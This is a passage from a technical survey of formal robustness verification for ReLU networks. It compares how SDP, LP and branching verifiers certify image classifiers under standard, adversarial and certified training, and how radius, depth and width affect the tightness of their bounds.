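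The remaining difficulty is the requirement that P has the form s sᵀ, which means that P must be positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and have rank one. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, but those of rank one do not, so the relaxation keeps the first condition and drops the second. A positive semidefinite matrix of higher rank factors as V Vᵀ, so each of its entries is an inner product of two rows of V. These rows are the vectors that replaced the numbers in the earlier discussion of when the relaxation is exact.

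A two-neuron example adapted from Raghunathan and colleagues shows what the semidefinite relaxation gains over the triangle relaxation. Let v₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and v₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let the margin be 2.5 − v₁ − v₂. The maximum of v₁ + v₂ is 2, so the true smallest margin is 0.5. Each neuron's input z ranges over [−2, 2], and the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to (z + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive an input of 1 and the triangle allows each to output 1.5, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.5.

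In the SDP, the sphere that holds a neuron's output vector limits the output to half of the input's value plus half of the input vector's length. If the vectors for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ could both have length 2, the SDP bound would also be −0.5. But they are the two diagonals of a parallelogram whose sides, the vectors for x₁ and x₂, have length at most 1. The squares of the diagonals then add up to at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2, and the bound is

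2.5 − (1 + √2) ≈ 0.086,

which is enough for a certificate. The triangle grants each neuron its full error regardless of the other. In the SDP a longer vector for one neuron's input leaves less length for the other's.

The SDP's advantage over the LP grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1, where each weight is randomly 1 or −1, and upper-bound the sum of the outputs. The LP's bound is at least md/2, while the SDP's is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. For m = d, the LP bound grows like d² and the SDP bound no faster than d^1.5. The weights are untrained, so standard training does not cause this difference.

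### Networks trained without regard to the relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three fully connected MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Two were trained with certified methods, one using an LP-based bound and the other an older bound on the network's gradient. The third was adversarially trained. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test images on which the PGD attack succeeded and the share that each method failed to certify.

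| Training | PGD | SDP | LP | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, with the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Certified, with the LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarial | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

The LP and the gradient bound each give useful bounds only on the network trained with them. The SDP gives useful bounds on all three networks, and on both certified networks its bounds are tighter than those from the method used in training. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the LP's failure to unstable neurons. On a typical input, about 75% of the hidden neurons are unstable in the network trained with the gradient bound, compared with 20% in the one trained with the LP bound. A network can therefore have a good worst-case guarantee and still have many neurons for which the triangle relaxation is loose.

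The LP certified no images on the adversarially trained network, but this result overstates its weakness. Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic to compute the intermediate bounds for both the LP and the SDP. Dathathri and colleagues later certified 26.6% of images on the same network with an LP.

Most of the images that the SDP failed to certify were close to being misclassified. Their average margin under PGD was 1.2 logits, compared with 4.5 for the certified images, and a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of them.

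The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of training, though, because none of the networks had standard training. The adversarially trained network was also tested at a radius well below the 0.3 used in training, which may have made it easier to certify. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, five times as long as the LP.

### Matched training and verification radii

Dathathri and colleagues used the iterative solver described earlier to make the SDP practical for networks of around 10,000 neurons. Most of their adversarially trained networks were trained and verified at the same radius. Two of the networks in the table are fully connected networks that Salman and colleagues had trained, with two layers of 100 neurons each. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies, which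 were measured on 500 MNIST test images.

| Network | Training | ε | PGD accuracy | SDP verified accuracy | LP verified accuracy | PGD survivors the SDP leaves uncertified | PGD survivors the LP leaves uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% | 8% | over 99% |
| Fully connected | Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.0% | 79.2% | 33.2% | 6% | 60% |
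| Fully connected | Standard | 0.05 | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% | 40% | 96% |

LP bounds can rank networks in the wrong order. The LP verified accuracy is 0.4% for the adversarially trained convolutional network and 33.2% for the fully connected one. But the SDP proves an accuracy of 87.8% for the convolutional network, which is higher than the fully connected network's accuracy under PGD, so the convolutional network is the more robust of the two.

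The two fully connected networks have the same architecture but were evaluated at different radii. They can still be compared at ε = 0.05, because a certificate at 0.1 also covers every smaller perturbation. At 0.05, the adversarially trained network therefore has a verified accuracy of at least 79.2%, while the standardly trained one has 28.0%. The adversarially trained network's PGD accuracy at 0.05 can't exceed its 96.8% accuracy on unperturbed images, so the SDP fails to certify at most 18% of the images that survive PGD. That is less than half the share for the standardly trained network. But this compares a robust network with a fragile one, since PGD attacks on the standardly trained network succeed for more than half of all images at 0.05.

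The CIFAR-10 results include no standardly trained network for comparison. An adversarially trained convolutional network with a training radius of 2.2/255 had a PGD accuracy of 53.8% at ε = 2/255, an SDP verified accuracy of 39.6% and an LP verified accuracy of 5.8%. Dathathri and colleagues give the same two verified accuracies for a network trained on a mixture of standard and adversarial loss, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

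Another figure in their results is almost certainly wrong. They list a verified accuracy of 34.4% for a complete mixed-integer verifier on the adversarially trained fully connected network, a figure they took from Salman and colleagues. In the original, 34.37% is the certified error, so the verified accuracy is 65.6%. (They correctly converted the standardly trained network's error of 94.04% to a verified accuracy of 6.0%.) With the correction, the complete verifier certifies about twice as many images as the LP instead of barely more. It still falls well short of the SDP's 79.2%, although it had up to an hour per problem on a CPU and the SDP solver needed at most about 15 minutes on a GPU.

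### A low-rank version of the relaxation

For the fully connected networks above, the matrix P has 985 rows (one for the constant, 784 for the pixels and 200 for the neurons) and about 486,000 distinct entries. Chiu and Zhang store only the factor V, with r columns, so for r = 10 the solver handles fewer than 10,000 numbers. However, the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is only locally optimal.

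A local solution would be useless as a certificate by itself, because it could lie above the true optimum. Chiu and Zhang avoid this by taking the certificate from the dual problem, which is convex and is the same for every r. For any multipliers y ≥ 0 on the inequalities and z on the equations,

smallest margin ≥ z₀ + R² · min(0, λ_min),

where z₀ is the multiplier on the condition that the constant equals 1, R² is a limit on the total squared length of the vectors, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix S(y, z) built from the weights and the multipliers. A poor local solution can make this bound loose but never wrong.

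The method starts from a perturbed image found by PGD and adds small random numbers in the extra dimensions. A general-purpose nonlinear solver then looks for a local optimum and returns it with its multipliers. If λ_min is zero or very close to it, the bound essentially equals the value the solver reached, which proves that this value is the global optimum. If λ_min is clearly negative, its eigenvector is a direction in which the solution can improve once the vectors have one more dimension, so the method raises r by one and continues from there.

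The multipliers are guaranteed to exist only if no ReLU's input is exactly zero. Guaranteeing that the method reaches the global optimum in general may also require r to be as large as about √n for n neurons, but in Chiu and Zhang's experience r = 10 was enough.

Of the two versions tested, the basic one uses no intermediate bounds, and the fuller one adds the intervals that the full LP verifier computes. Any difference between the fuller version and the LP therefore comes from the relaxation, not from better intervals.

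### Standard and adversarial training at equal PGD robustness

Chiu and Zhang verified three of Salman and colleagues' fully connected networks, one each with standard, adversarial and certified training. Both kinds of robust training had used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They ran the LP, the two SDP versions and α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines α-CROWN's bounds with branching and won the field's international competition in 2021 and 2022. Each number below is a count out of the first 1,000 correctly classified images. The perturbations are in the ℓ2 norm, and rows are grouped together if PGD fails to cause misclassification on similar numbers of images.

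| Training | ℓ2 radius | Survive PGD | LP | α,β-CROWN | SDP without intermediate bounds | SDP with intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 209 | 672 | 757 | 762 |
| Standard | 0.5 | 732 | 232 | 424 | 534 | 696 |
| Certified | 1.0 | 755 | 411 | 641 | 708 | 730 |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 11 | 248 | 392 | 411 |
| Standard | 0.7 | 485 | 37 | 124 | 187 | 381 |
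| Certified | 1.5 | 505 | 23 | 316 | 350 | 391 |

The LP bounds look about equally loose for the adversarially and standardly trained networks. In the first group, the LP certifies 27% of the PGD survivors for the adversarially trained network and 32% for the standardly trained one. α,β-CROWN certifies 87% and 58%, respectively, and the SDP without intermediate bounds certifies 98% and 73%. So adversarial training made the network much easier to verify with these two methods, but not with the LP's triangle relaxation.

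The comparison slightly favors the adversarially trained network, because 774 of its images survive PGD, compared with 732 for the standardly trained network. A rough correction is to interpolate between the standardly trained network's results at radii of 0.3 and 0.5, to the point where 774 of its images would survive. This gives it about 345 certificates from the LP, 510 from α,β-CROWN, and 610 and 745 from the two SDP versions. The adversarially trained network still has more certificates from the stronger methods, but the standardly trained network now has more from the LP.

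Adding intermediate bounds removes most of the difference between the SDP's results on the two networks. In the first group, the bounds add 162 certificates for the standardly trained network and 5 for the adversarially trained one. In the second group, they add 194 and 19. The SDP results from Dathathri and colleagues had shown that intermediate bounds matter on an adversarially trained network, but here they matter far more on the standardly trained one, at least for ℓ2 perturbations.

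Certified training has a clear advantage only under the LP in the first group, the kind of bound used in that training. Under both SDP versions, the adversarially trained network has more certified inputs at a radius of 1.0, and a smaller share of the inputs on which it withstands PGD goes uncertified at 1.5.

The picture changes for ℓ∞ perturbations, which Chiu and Zhang tested on the same three networks.

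| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Survive PGD | LP | α,β-CROWN | SDP without intermediate bounds | SDP with intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.13 | 731 | 46 | 673 | 574 | 632 |
| Standard | 0.03 | 775 | 278 | 713 | 617 | 729 |
| Certified | 0.15 | 727 | 545 | 672 | 597 | 672 |

α,β-CROWN now certifies 92% of the PGD survivors for both the adversarially and the standardly trained network. The LP certifies 6% and 36%, so the adversarially trained network is much the looser of the two. The SDP with intermediate bounds also favors the standardly trained network, with 94% against 86%. Interpolating the standardly trained network's results to 731 survivors gives about 246 certificates from the LP, 657 from α,β-CROWN, and 559 and 675 from the SDP versions, which leaves the conclusion the same.

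This agrees with the LP error rates of Salman and colleagues, where adversarial training gave no advantage once the networks were matched by PGD error. So adversarially trained networks don't always have the large advantage under strong verifiers that they had in the ℓ2 results.

The radius at which the match occurs may be part of the explanation. Because the adversarially trained network resists ℓ∞ perturbations, PGD needs a radius more than four times as large as for the standardly trained network to do comparable damage. In the ℓ2 norm it needs only twice the radius. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, which in the ℓ∞ test could cancel any effect of the training that made the network easier to bound. Nobody has counted the unstable neurons in both settings to test this.

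This conflict disappears when the two networks are compared at the same radius. The adversarially trained network's ℓ2 certificates at radius 1.0 also hold at 0.7, so the basic SDP gives it at least 757 certificates at 0.7, four times as many as the standardly trained network has.

All of these comparisons use one small MNIST architecture, with one network per training method. The ℓ2 results also test two of the networks against a norm they weren't trained for. Chiu and Zhang ran α,β-CROWN on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds per image, and it averaged 253 seconds on the standardly trained network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.7. Many of those images must have come close to the limit, so faster hardware might narrow the gap between the networks.

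The time limit also does not explain every missing certificate. On the network from certified training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, α,β-CROWN certified 818 images, fewer than the LP's 829, but it averaged 0.2 seconds per image, so hardly any image can have reached the limit. The verifier seems to have stopped early for some other reason, perhaps its settings, and its counts may understate what it can do.

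### How training affects the running time of complete verifiers

For a complete verifier, the effect of training shows up in how long it takes to settle an image. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable ReLU with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These conditions force v to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the upper limit on v would be highest at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where it equals u(z − l)/(u − l), the chord of the triangle relaxation. The solver therefore starts with the triangle LP and branches on the values of a until it has an answer.

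A stable ReLU doesn't need such a variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute intervals with fast interval arithmetic, then solve LPs only for the neurons whose state is still undecided. Training and tighter intervals can both shorten the search by leaving fewer neurons undecided.

On a convolutional MNIST network from certified training at ε = 0.1, the verifier settled every image, taking 3.5 seconds on average. Nearly all of that time went into computing intervals. The search took 0.08 seconds, and at least half of the images needed no branching. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the intervals over all valid images instead of only those within the radius, the average search grew from 0.08 to 56 seconds and from about 2 subproblems to 650. Certified training alone does not make the search short, because the verifier also needs tight intervals to identify stable neurons.

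This verifier could also certify adversarially trained networks. Raghunathan and colleagues quote its certified errors as 4.4% for a convolutional network from certified training and 7.2% for an adversarially trained one.

The mixed-integer runs of Salman and colleagues, which settled every image after certified training, allow a comparison of adversarial and standard training on one architecture. With adversarial training, 1.6% of test images were left undecided at ε = 0.03 and 18% at 0.1. With standard training, 3.3% were left undecided at 0.02, 28% at 0.03 and 41% at 0.05, so the share at 0.03 was about 18 times as large as with adversarial training. PGD does similar damage to the adversarially trained network at 0.1 and the standardly trained one at 0.03, and the difference between the undecided shares at those radii is much smaller (18% and 28%).

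Chiu and Zhang's reported average times for α,β-CROWN follow the same order. The table uses the groups with similar PGD counts from the previous comparison.

| Norm and approximate number of PGD survivors | Certified training | Adversarial training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 730 to 775 | 10 s | 24 s | 159 s |
| ℓ2, 470 to 505 | 64 s | 138 s | 253 s |
| ℓ∞, 725 to 775 | 0.3 s | 11 s | 16 s |

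The standardly trained network takes the longest to verify in every group, but in the ℓ∞ norm it takes only slightly longer than the adversarially trained one. These times also depend on how quickly the verifier finds adversarial examples, so a longer time does not necessarily mean looser initial bounds.

### Semidefinite bounds inside linear propagation

Most SDP verifiers are too slow for large networks. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a semidefinite relaxation to improve the linear bounds that α-CROWN propagates. Bound propagation gives loose bounds for ℓ2 perturbations because it encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of α-CROWN's linear bound and recalculates only the constant term, using the ball instead of the box.

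Take the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1 around zero. Bound propagation encloses the ball in the square from −1 to 1, where ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½, and gets the lower bound

−½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1.

The constant has to be −1 because of the corner at x₁ = x₂ = 1, which lies outside the ball. On the ball, −1/√2 ≈ −0.707 is enough. Using this constant raises the minimum of the linear bound over the ball from −1.707 to −1.414, which is the function's true minimum.

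For one layer of n ReLUs and a ball of radius ρ around zero, let g be the vector of slopes and g⁻ the same vector with its positive entries set to zero. The constant in bound propagation is −ρ‖g⁻‖₁. The new constant is −ρ‖g⁻‖₂, which can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude. Chiu and colleagues prove that no better constant exists for these slopes in this case. For balls around other points and for deeper networks, they give a valid formula with one extra parameter per layer, but the size of the improvement has to be measured experimentally.

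The table shows some of their results for 200 images per network. "Lipschitz bound" is a simple method that multiplies the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a perturbation. BICCOS is the branching verifier with cutting planes from the previous section.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | PGD accuracy | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 38% | 29% | 32.5% |
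| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% | 17% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 39% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

SDP-CROWN closes most of the gap on the convolutional networks, including one with 65,000 neurons, where it took 73 seconds per image. On the small fully connected network, BICCOS does better than SDP-CROWN, and the low-rank SDP with intermediate bounds certifies 53% of images, almost all of those that survive PGD. But the low-rank SDP took about 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN, and was too slow for the other networks.

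These results are limited evidence about adversarial training because Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have a small upper limit on how fast the output can change anywhere in the input space. They did this so that the guarantees would be meaningful, and it explains why the simple Lipschitz bound does so well. As with the networks of Raghunathan and colleagues, training for one certificate left a different one nearly useless. A method that needs very little compute could prove robustness for most of the images that survived PGD, but α-CROWN certified almost none of them.

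## Experiments that vary the radius and the architecture

A comparison at a single radius can depend heavily on the choice of radius. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from the previous section, raising the ℓ∞ verification radius from 0.10 to 0.13 reduces the number of images the LP certifies from 314 to 46 out of 1,000, while the number that survive PGD falls only from 831 to 731. The training radius and the architecture can matter just as much, and few experiments vary one of the three while holding the others fixed.

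### How bounds fall away from the PGD margin

At a radius of zero, every bound equals the true margin. Chiu and Zhang plotted how the bounds change as the ℓ2 radius grows, for their three networks with standard, adversarial and certified training. Each point averages 90 margins, from nine wrong classes for each of ten test images. The bounds from linear propagation and the LP drop well below the PGD margin while it is still positive, but the SDP bounds stay close to it over most of that range.

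Only that range matters for certification, because once the PGD margin is negative for some wrong class, PGD has found an adversarial example and no valid bound can certify the image. The NP-hardness of verification suggests that no fast method is exact on every network, but a relaxation can still be exact on a particular network at any radius. For example, the triangle bound is exact at any radius for the margin 0.2 + ReLU(x). Chiu and Zhang's claim that NP-hardness forces every relaxation to become loose at a large enough radius is therefore too strong for individual networks.

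The averaged curves also hide the wrong class with the smallest margin. The network misclassifies an image if its margin over any wrong class is negative, so the average can stay positive at radii where many images already have adversarial examples. Counts of certified images are more informative, so the table gives the share of PGD survivors that each method certified, calculated from Chiu and Zhang's counts.

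| Training | ℓ2 radius | Survive PGD (of 1,000) | LP | SDP without intermediate bounds | SDP with intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3 | 916 | 79% | 95% | 99% |
| Standard | 0.5 | 732 | 32% | 73% | 95% |
| Standard | 0.7 | 485 | 8% | 39% | 79% |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 27% | 98% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 1.3 | 614 | 4% | 91% | 93% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 2% | 83% | 87% |
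| Certified | 1.0 | 755 | 54% | 94% | 97% |
| Certified | 1.3 | 612 | 10% | 77% | 84% |
| Certified | 1.5 | 505 | 5% | 69% | 77% |

The LP becomes nearly useless on all three networks while about half the images still survive PGD. On the standardly trained network, the SDP's gain from intermediate bounds also grows with the radius, from 5 percentage points at 0.3 to 40 at 0.7.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the share of inputs that the LP certifies drops at a larger radius after certified training than after adversarial training. Both networks were trained at radius 0.10. Among inputs for which PGD finds no adversarial example, the LP certifies 96% at that radius for the network with certified training and 38% for the adversarially trained network. At radius 0.15, it certifies 75% and 2%, respectively.

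Chiu and Zhang also tested one image of a handwritten 1 at several ℓ2 radii on the adversarially trained network, with 7 as the wrong class. All the verifiers gave a positive bound at a radius of 0.5. At 1.0 only the two SDP versions did, and both still did at 1.7. At 2.0, PGD found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a 7. The LP bound therefore stopped being positive somewhere between 25% and 50% of the radius at which PGD succeeded, while the SDP bounds stayed positive up to at least 85% of it.

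Bounds can fall faster with the radius on larger networks. In the SDP-CROWN experiments, Chiu and colleagues plotted bounds for three networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. α-CROWN's bound dropped fastest on the largest network, which has 65,000 neurons. On the two convolutional networks, the constant terms of α-CROWN's linear bounds, averaged over all layers, fell sharply as the radius grew, while SDP-CROWN's changed much less. This fits the explanation that α-CROWN loses tightness by enclosing an ℓ2 ball in a box.

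### Critical radii of individual images

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers to search for the largest ℓ∞ radius at which each image is provably safe, instead of fixing a radius. They call the exact value of this radius the critical ε. For most MNIST networks, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with a one-hour limit per query.

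The first experiment covered 12 fully connected MNIST networks with standard training. The mean certified radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068. For 11 of the networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution in a statistical test. This distribution has a long upper tail, so a few images can have radii far above the median, which is one reason mean and median radii can rank networks differently.

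The distributions also cross, so which network looks more robust depends on the radius, even with almost exact verification. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on all the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

Bosman and colleagues then repeated the search on networks trained differently. In training, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, as a less computationally demanding alternative to PGD. The gap in the table is the average distance between the largest radius at which robustness was proved and the smallest at which an adversarial example was found.

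| MNIST network | Training | Mean certified radius | Average gap | Gap as share of certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | Standard | 0.031 | 0.002 | 6% |
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | FGSM | 0.174 | 0.003 | 2% |
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | PGD | 0.268 | 0.003 | 1% |
| Fully connected, 3,000 neurons | Standard | 0.073 | 0.003 | 4% |
| Fully connected, 3,000 neurons | FGSM | 0.223 | 0.003 | 1% |
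| Fully connected, 3,000 neurons | PGD | 0.290 | 0.003 | 1% |
| ConvSmall, 5,000 neurons | Standard | 0.138 | 0.012 | 9% |
| ConvSmall, 5,000 neurons | PGD | 0.159 | 0.037 | 23% |
| ConvSmall, 5,000 neurons | Certified (DiffAI) | 0.149 | 0.006 | 4% |
| ConvMed, 8,000 neurons | Standard | 0.127 | 0.016 | 13% |
| ConvMed, 8,000 neurons | PGD, radius 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 40% |
| ConvMed, 8,000 neurons | PGD, radius 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.036 | 13% |

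PGD training multiplied the mean certified radius by about nine on one fully connected network and about four on the other. The gaps on both remained close to the grid spacing of 0.002, so most of the fall in the last column reflects larger radii rather than better bounds. On ConvSmall, PGD training raised the certified radius by only 15% and tripled the gap, so much of that network's extra resistance to attack is unproven.

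These gaps do not measure the effect of the relaxation alone, because a complete verifier also leaves a gap whenever it runs out of time or memory. Bosman and colleagues used a different verifier for the convolutional networks, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

PGD training also raised the number of timed-out queries, from 3 to 178 on the smaller fully connected network and from 40 to 227 on the larger one. The search runs many of its queries close to each image's own critical radius, where proofs and counterexamples are both hard to find, and for the PGD-trained networks those queries are also at much larger radii. This may explain why timeouts increased here even though α,β-CROWN needed less time for adversarially trained networks in the previous section.

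### The radius used in training

Dathathri and colleagues trained all the networks in the next table on CIFAR-10 and verified them at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. CNN-A has about 10,000 neurons and CNN-B about 20,000. "Mixed" training minimises the average of the standard and adversarial losses.

| Network | Training | Training radius | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | SDP verified | LP verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
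| CNN-A | Adversarial | 2.2/255 | 68.7% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-A | Adversarial | 4.4/255 | 56.4% | 49.4% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| CNN-A | Mixed | 2.2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-A | Mixed | 4.4/255 | 67.8% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CNN-B | Adversarial | 2.2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CNN-B | Adversarial | 4.4/255 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

Doubling the training radius raised LP verified accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points in all three pairs, while PGD accuracy changed by less than five points. On the adversarially trained CNN-A, the LP's verified accuracy came within about a point of the SDP's. The SDP gained almost nothing on that network, but it gained 8 and 13 points on the other two.

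The suspected copying error involves the first and third rows, which have identical verified accuracies. Dathathri and colleagues report running the SDP on 100 images for the first row and 500 for the third. A figure of 39.6% is possible with 500 images but not with 100, which suggests that the first row contains the copied figure. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an MNIST result of 43.4% in the same table as the first row is also impossible with 100 images. The CNN-B pair shows the same effect whichever row is wrong.

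Training with the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 12 points. It may also have reduced the networks' sensitivity, leaving fewer unstable ReLUs at 2/255, but Dathathri and colleagues do not report how many ReLUs were unstable. The networks may also have become easier to bound because they learned a less detailed function.

The benefit in the table seems to come from training at a larger radius than the one being verified, since a large training radius does not help if the verification radius grows with it. Dathathri and colleagues trained another CNN-A at 8.8/255 and verified it at 8/255. PGD accuracy was 30.6%, SDP verified accuracy 18.0% and LP verified accuracy 3.8%, so of the inputs that withstood PGD, the LP left 88% uncertified and the SDP 41%. On MNIST, raising both radii from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the share that the SDP left uncertified from 8% to 46%.

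ConvMed provides a second test, on MNIST. Raising the PGD training radius from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubled the mean certified radius and reduced the gap from 0.053 to 0.036. Test accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not inevitable. (Bosman and colleagues describe 0.1 and 0.3 as perturbation radii in one place and 0.3 as a weight in another.)

### Mixing standard and adversarial losses

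Mixed training lies between standard and adversarial training, so comparing it with adversarial training at the same training and verification radii is a fairly direct test of how the adversarial loss affects tightness.

When CNN-A was trained at a radius of 8.8/255 and verified at 8/255, switching from adversarial to mixed training raised clean accuracy from 46.9% to 56.7%. PGD accuracy fell from 30.6% to 26.4%, SDP verified accuracy from 18.0% to 9.0%, and LP verified accuracy from 3.8% to 0.1%. Lower robustness explains only part of the drop in SDP verified accuracy, because the share of PGD-robust images that the SDP certified also fell, from 59% to 34%.

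Dathathri and colleagues conclude that mixed training makes networks less verifiable across verification methods. Their results at a training radius of 4.4/255 support this for the LP but not for the SDP. Mixed training gave lower LP verified accuracy than adversarial training (26.8% versus 38.9%) but higher SDP verified accuracy (47.8% versus 40.0%). The SDP certified 86% of PGD survivors with mixed training and 81% with adversarial training, but sampling error could explain that difference because the adversarial result rests on 100 images. The figures for the two training methods at 2.2/255 are identical, so they can't settle the question.

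### A larger network, or a harder problem for the solver

With adversarial training at a radius of 2.2/255, CNN-B has a higher PGD accuracy than CNN-A (64.0% against 53.8%) but a lower SDP verified accuracy. The SDP fails to certify 49% of the images that withstand PGD on CNN-B, compared with 26% on CNN-A. At a training radius of 4.4/255, these shares fall to 26% and 19%, and CNN-B has the higher verified accuracy.

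Both networks have two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected hidden layer. CNN-B has two to four times as many filters, 250 neurons instead of 100 in the fully connected layer, and roughly ten times as many parameters. It also uses different filter sizes and strides, so the comparison measures the effect of several changes at once.

Part of CNN-B's wider gap could come from the solver. The eigenvalue penalty in the certified bound grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so the same small error adds twice as large a penalty on CNN-B. Dathathri and colleagues limited the solver to 150,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and could not measure the optimisation gap on networks of this size.

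The LP results suggest that the relaxation is also looser on CNN-B. LP verified accuracy is lower on CNN-B at both training radii, even though the LP doesn't involve the eigenvalue penalty. This is only indirect evidence about the SDP, since the two relaxations lose tightness in different ways.

Chiu and colleagues verified their own networks, also named CNN-A and CNN-B, at an ℓ2 radius of 24/255. SDP-CROWN certified 88% of the inputs that survived a PGD attack on CNN-A and 83% on CNN-B, while the branching verifier BICCOS certified 36% and 5%. A larger network therefore need not be much harder to certify, although the Lipschitz training may have removed much of the difficulty.

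Their results on three more CIFAR-10 architectures show how much the effect of architecture depends on the verifier. Across all five networks at this radius, SDP-CROWN certified between 83% and 91% of PGD survivors, while α-CROWN certified between 0% and 52%. On CNN-C, solving the LP exactly with the tightest LP-based intermediate bounds gave a verified accuracy of 24.5%, the same as α-CROWN. SDP-CROWN verified 42.5%, and PGD accuracy was 47%, so the LP relaxation limited α-CROWN more than its optimisation did.

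### Depth, width and other features

Chiu and Zhang adversarially trained three fully connected MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The networks had four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Without intermediate bounds, the SDP became loose at six layers and looser than the LP at nine. With the LP's intermediate bounds added, the SDP was much tighter than the LP at every depth, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

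This looks like a relaxation gap, because both versions used the same solver, which can detect when it has stopped short of the SDP optimum. However, Chiu and Zhang do not list the remaining optimisation gaps for these networks, so the solver could also have contributed. The result agrees with the earlier theory that the basic SDP is usually loose with several hidden layers.

Salman and colleagues measured radii on ten images. Regrouped by architecture, their measurements show a similar effect for the LP. Going from two to nine hidden layers of 100 neurons each widened the median gap between certified and attacked radii by 11 percentage points after standard training and 31 after adversarial training. Extra convolutional layers widened the gap only after standard training.

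Depth mattered less in the larger samples of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. On their standardly trained networks, the LP certified a similar share of the inputs that survived the attack with six layers as with nine at the same radius. Going from six to nine layers raised that share with 100 neurons per layer and lowered it with 200, in both cases by less than five percentage points. These networks were already fairly deep, so most of the harm from adding layers may come from the first few.

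Bosman and colleagues' results fit that idea, though they measured verification time instead of tightness. The average query took about 2, 26 and 25 minutes on standardly trained networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The mean certified radius also roughly doubled between two and four layers, from 0.034 to 0.067, so both the radius and the depth increased.

Width has a more regular effect in the MNIST results of Salman and colleagues. As the width factor of their convolutional network rose from 1 to 8, the median gap grew by 16 points with standard training and 18 with adversarial training. It also grew in the untrained versions, up to a width factor of 4. On CIFAR-10, the gap increased steadily only in the untrained networks. The theory of width covered earlier applies only to IBP.

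It is unclear whether convolution itself loosens bounds, because none of these experiments compares a convolutional network with a fully connected one of similar size and training. The evidence on skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, is even weaker. Bosman and colleagues included one network with skip connections on CIFAR-10 but left it out of their analysis. Their verifier settled no query for 19% of the test images after standard training and 60% after FGSM training. All the networks in this section use ReLUs, so they provide no evidence about other activation functions.

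The table below lists the measured effects. It counts networks with different weights separately, even if they share an architecture.

| Variable | Effect on tightness | Networks | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger verification radius | Looser bounds; the LP fails long before the SDP | 6 | Fewer images survive PGD; averages hide the closest wrong class |
| Larger training radius, with a fixed verification radius | Much tighter LP bounds; SDP gains vary | 6, plus 2 tested at their critical radii | Lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10; one suspect result |
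| Mixed instead of adversarial loss | Looser LP bounds; SDP results conflict | 4 | Different numbers of test images; different accuracy |
| Larger convolutional network (CNN-B instead of CNN-A) | Looser bounds, especially with linear methods | 6 | Several design changes at once; solver error; Lipschitz training in one pair |
| More layers | Usually looser, but not in every comparison | 15 | More neurons; ten images per network in many cases |
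| Wider layers | Looser on MNIST; no clear trend after training on CIFAR-10 | 20 | More neurons; ten images per network |
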